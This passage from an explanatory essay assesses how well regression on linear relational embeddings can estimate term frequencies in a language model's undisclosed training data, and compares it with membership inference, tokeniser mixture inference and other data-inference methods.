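Suppose a random forest fitted on OLMo-7B, which was trained on two trillion tokens, predicts that a term occurs 40,000 times. You guess that the closed-data model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so you scale the estimate up to 300,000. If the true total was three trillion, the estimate should have been 60,000, and both your guess and your estimate were five times too high.

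When the assumed total is five times too high, the final estimate is within a factor of ten only if the forest's own prediction is at most 50 times too low or twice too high. You can avoid guessing the total by reporting a rate. For example, 40,000 occurrences in two trillion tokens is 20 per billion, whatever the size of the other corpus.

The multiplication also assumes that a linear map reflects a term's share of the training text, an assumption that fits poorly with the thresholds. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo's maps depend on the absolute number of co-occurrences, and in that case the forest's prediction would need no rescaling. GPT-J trained on about a fifth as many tokens as OLMo-7B. If only the count mattered, its threshold should be about 2,000, and if only the share mattered, about 400. The measured threshold, 1,097, lies between the two, although other differences between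 the models could have affected it. For the closed-data model above, the estimate is 40,000 if only the count matters and 300,000 if only the share does. Merullo and colleagues report results only with the scaling, so it isn't clear how much it helps.

### Access to weights

You can't fit an LRE without the model's weights, because computing the Jacobian requires backpropagating from the model's output to the subject's hidden state. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of one output number, so a full Jacobian for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state takes 4,096 passes, or about 33,000 for eight examples. Valer and colleagues note that this step takes a lot of compute and makes the estimates more variable.

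Rohweder and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating only the product of a Jacobian and a given vector, which takes a small, fixed number of passes. This is enough to measure faithfulness, but the causality score requires inverting the Jacobian, which normally means computing all of it. Hard causality was the forest's most important input.

The method therefore cannot be used on API-only models. Some APIs return token probabilities, which would supply the log probability and accuracy inputs, but in OLMo-7B a random forest given only those two inputs predicted object counts barely better than guessing the average.

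No published work seems to have applied the regression to a model whose training data are actually undisclosed, since Merullo and colleagues only treated GPT-J as closed. Rohweder and colleagues have since measured faithfulness in closed-data models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, so part of the second step is already done for those models, but they didn't measure causality or estimate any frequencies.

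### Assumptions behind an estimate

The method assumes that a causality score corresponds to the same co-occurrence count in every model. The three known thresholds differ by a factor of four, however, so the same score can go with quite different counts. If larger models need fewer co-occurrences, a forest fitted on OLMo-7B will overestimate counts for a larger model, because the larger model's better maps will raise the forest's estimates. Merullo and colleagues tested transfer only between models of six and seven billion parameters, while some models with public weights have around a trillion.

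At best, the method estimates how often a term appeared during training, which can differ from the number of documents that contain it. Developers remove duplicates, so a press release on 500 websites may be in the corpus only once. They also train on the same text more than once. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 7B finished its first pass through the corpus after about 452,000 updates and trained for 556,000, or roughly 1.25 passes. An estimate of 30,000 exposures could mean 30,000 documents seen once or 10,000 documents seen three times each.

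This also affects the open-data model that supplies the true counts. If the model trained on a corpus for 1.25 epochs and you count terms in only one copy, every count is a fifth too low.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic text generated by other models. A model can encounter a fact thousands of times in generated exercises even if few human documents mention it. The estimate might then be accurate about how often the model saw the fact but mislead readers who assume that people wrote the text.

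The method assumes that a model learned from its own corpus, which may not hold for distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. A student that matches its teacher well might acquire linear maps that reflect the teacher's training text. Marconato and colleagues' proof makes this plausible, though it doesn't cover the earlier layers from which an LRE starts.

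Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it as a chatbot, but some traces of pretraining frequency survive. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) found that fine-tuned versions of OLMo still judged the popularity of names in line with the names' counts in the pretraining data.

Nobody has checked whether the six LRE scores are as stable. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares the linearity of 70 relations in eleven models before fine-tuning with how well the knowledge generalises afterwards. If fine-tuning affects linear relations differently from others, it could distort the scores the forest uses. When the developer has released the base model (the version before fine-tuning), it is safer to measure that.

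Merullo and colleagues do not guarantee that the method works in settings they didn't test, and they "would caution drawing strong conclusions without additional information". They recommend combining it with other ways of inferring training data. In the workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, they proposed it for "theorizing about possible data sources", which seems an appropriate use given the method's error.

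### Other ways to infer training data

| Method | What you need | What you get | Works on API-only models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRE regression | Weights, an open-data model for calibration, the token total | A rough count for a term | No |
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities for a text; for the strongest attacks, many reference models | A guess at whether the text was in the training data | Only if the interface returns probabilities |
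| Tokeniser mixture inference | The tokeniser's merge list and sample text for each category | Shares of languages, code and sources | If the tokeniser is public |
| Recovery from weights | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and candidate text | Substitute documents, or topic shares, for the fine-tuning data | No |
| Embedding norms | Weights and a reference corpus | How common single tokens were | No |
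| Behavioural signals | Answers to prompts | A ranking of names | Yes |

The simplest membership inference attacks measure the probability a model assigns to a text, on the theory that it assigns higher probabilities to text it trained on. Many published successes turned out to depend on the test data. One well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training text and articles from after January 2023 as the comparison. In earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only the words in the articles, without access to the language model, identified 94.7% of the training articles at a 5% false-positive rate.

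Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from checkpoints. Because developers shuffle the training data, sequences from just before and just after a checkpoint are the same kind of text, but only the earlier ones have influenced its weights. They scored attacks by *AUC*, the probability that a random training text gets a higher membership score than a random unused one, so 0.5 is chance. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models, and the five tested on OLMo 7B scored between 0.490 and 0.521.

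Stronger attacks train many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and compare the target model with both groups. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models of up to a billion parameters. The attacks worked, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. They are also hard to use on a closed-data model, because you need text that resembles its training data to train the reference models.

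It is hard for any method to detect whether a model was trained on a particular document. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) attributes the weak signal to the model's limited exposure to a single example and the redundancy of the corpus. Near-duplicates also make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. A co-occurrence count should be easier to detect because it adds up thousands of exposures.

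*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of a tokeniser's merges to infer the mixture of the tokeniser's training text. Each merge joins the pair of pieces that was most frequent at that point, which limits the possible mixtures.

For example, suppose pair A occurs 10 times per thousand tokens in English and twice in Python, and pair B occurs 4 times in English and 9 times in Python. If the tokeniser merged A first, and English made up a share α of its text, then:

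10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 9(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 7/13, so at least 54% of the text was English. Each of the tokeniser's thousands of merges adds constraints like this one. Hayase and colleagues then solved for the shares that violate the constraints least.

One method estimates the makeup of a tokeniser's training data from the tokeniser itself. On tokenisers trained on known mixtures of five languages, its typical error was a few hundredths of a percentage point. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the error was a little over one point. It estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English, and that code made up about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokeniser and an early Claude tokeniser. These models are available only through an API, but the method works on them because their developers published the tokenisers.

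This method is the obvious one to try first for the question about Java. Hayase and colleagues separated programming languages in their controlled tests, and the method is far more precise than an estimate within a factor of ten.

The method's weakness is that a tokeniser's training text can differ from the model's. OLMo reuses GPT-NeoX's tokeniser, which was trained on the Pile, so the method would recover the wrong corpus. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokeniser come from GPT-3.5's, and only the remaining 27,744 reflect Meta's choices. For the first LLaMA, the method estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokeniser's training data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokeniser on a different mixture.

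In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched a public corpus for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. A new model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy at sorting news articles, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly selected documents and 88% for one trained on the real fine-tuning data. On a task with 14 categories, training on the selected documents gave 60% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real data.

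In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the fine-tuning data came from each domain. The domains were the classes of standard datasets, such as news topics or review ratings. Their average error per domain was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

Both methods need the weights from before the training being studied. For pretraining, these are the random initial weights, which developers rarely release. The two methods are therefore useful for training after pretraining, which the LRE regression does not cover.

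*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) comes closest to estimating frequency in models with undisclosed data, including recent Qwen, MiniCPM and MiniMax models. It compares the length (norm) of each token's initial embedding with the token's frequency in a reference corpus. Up to a point, more common tokens have longer embeddings. In three of the models, the trend reverses above a frequency of about one in ten thousand tokens for Qwen3.8-27B and one in a hundred thousand for the other two, so one length can correspond to two frequencies. An embedding as short as those of tokens the developers never used probably received no training, which suggests the token was absent from the data. But the method works only on single tokens, mainly bytes.

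Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo which name in every pair is more popular and combined the answers into a ranking. They compared this ranking with how often each name occurs in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.795 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Asking instead for a popularity score between 0 and 1,000 gave lower correlations of 0.614 and 0.753, respectively.

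The choice of names inflates these correlations. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most common and the 200 rarest names from a sample of 5,000. A ranking that placed every common name above every rare one, in random order within each group, would have a correlation of 0.75. The method's correlation was about 0.3 among the rare names alone and about 0.5 among the common ones. Wikipedia page views, which require no model, had a correlation of 0.755 overall but only 0.10 among the rare names.

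An investigator may also be able to estimate training frequency more easily, from the probability a model gives a name on its own. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the average log probability that 22 models gave to entity names without any question or context, and found a mean correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views. Page views are only a stand-in, but this suggests that a model's probability for a name contains much of the information about how often it appeared in training.

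### What a tenfold error can and can't answer

A rough count can show whether a domain was well covered. Suppose the forest predicts two million occurrences for typical Java terms and 5,000 for typical Fortran terms. If both predictions are within a factor of ten of the true counts, the Java terms must be more common, because errors that large could reverse a gap of at most a hundredfold, and this gap is 400-fold.

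Single predictions are often off by more than a factor of ten, so a conclusion about a domain needs many terms. If the errors were independent, averaging over fifty terms would reduce the typical error from a factor of eight to about 1.3. But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every term, such as those from a wrong token total or from a model that forms linear maps at lower counts than OLMo-7B. Comparing two domains within the same model cancels much of this shared error, so relative estimates are more reliable than absolute ones.

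A poor linear map may be better evidence of a relation's frequency in the training data than a good one. If relations above the threshold nearly always have good maps, a relation without one is probably below it, while a relation with one could be on either side. Merullo and colleagues obscure this in their conclusion by stating that frequencies below the threshold "will not yield LREs". Before treating a poor map as a sign of rarity, you would have to rule out ambiguous names and shared first tokens as causes, and you would still have only a rough idea of the closed-data model's threshold.

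The method can't establish that a developer left a topic out, because the forest never predicts zero.

The method also can't show whether a developer used a particular document. Removing one article from a corpus in which a term occurs 50,000 times changes the count by 0.002%. Nor can it show whether a test question leaked into the training data, since a few copies would be enough to spoil the test but far too few to change any estimate. Even a novel is hard to detect, although its hero's name can occur two thousand times in the book and almost nowhere before publication. Reviews, summaries and fan pages repeat the name too, so a high estimate could also come from a corpus that contains only discussion of the novel.
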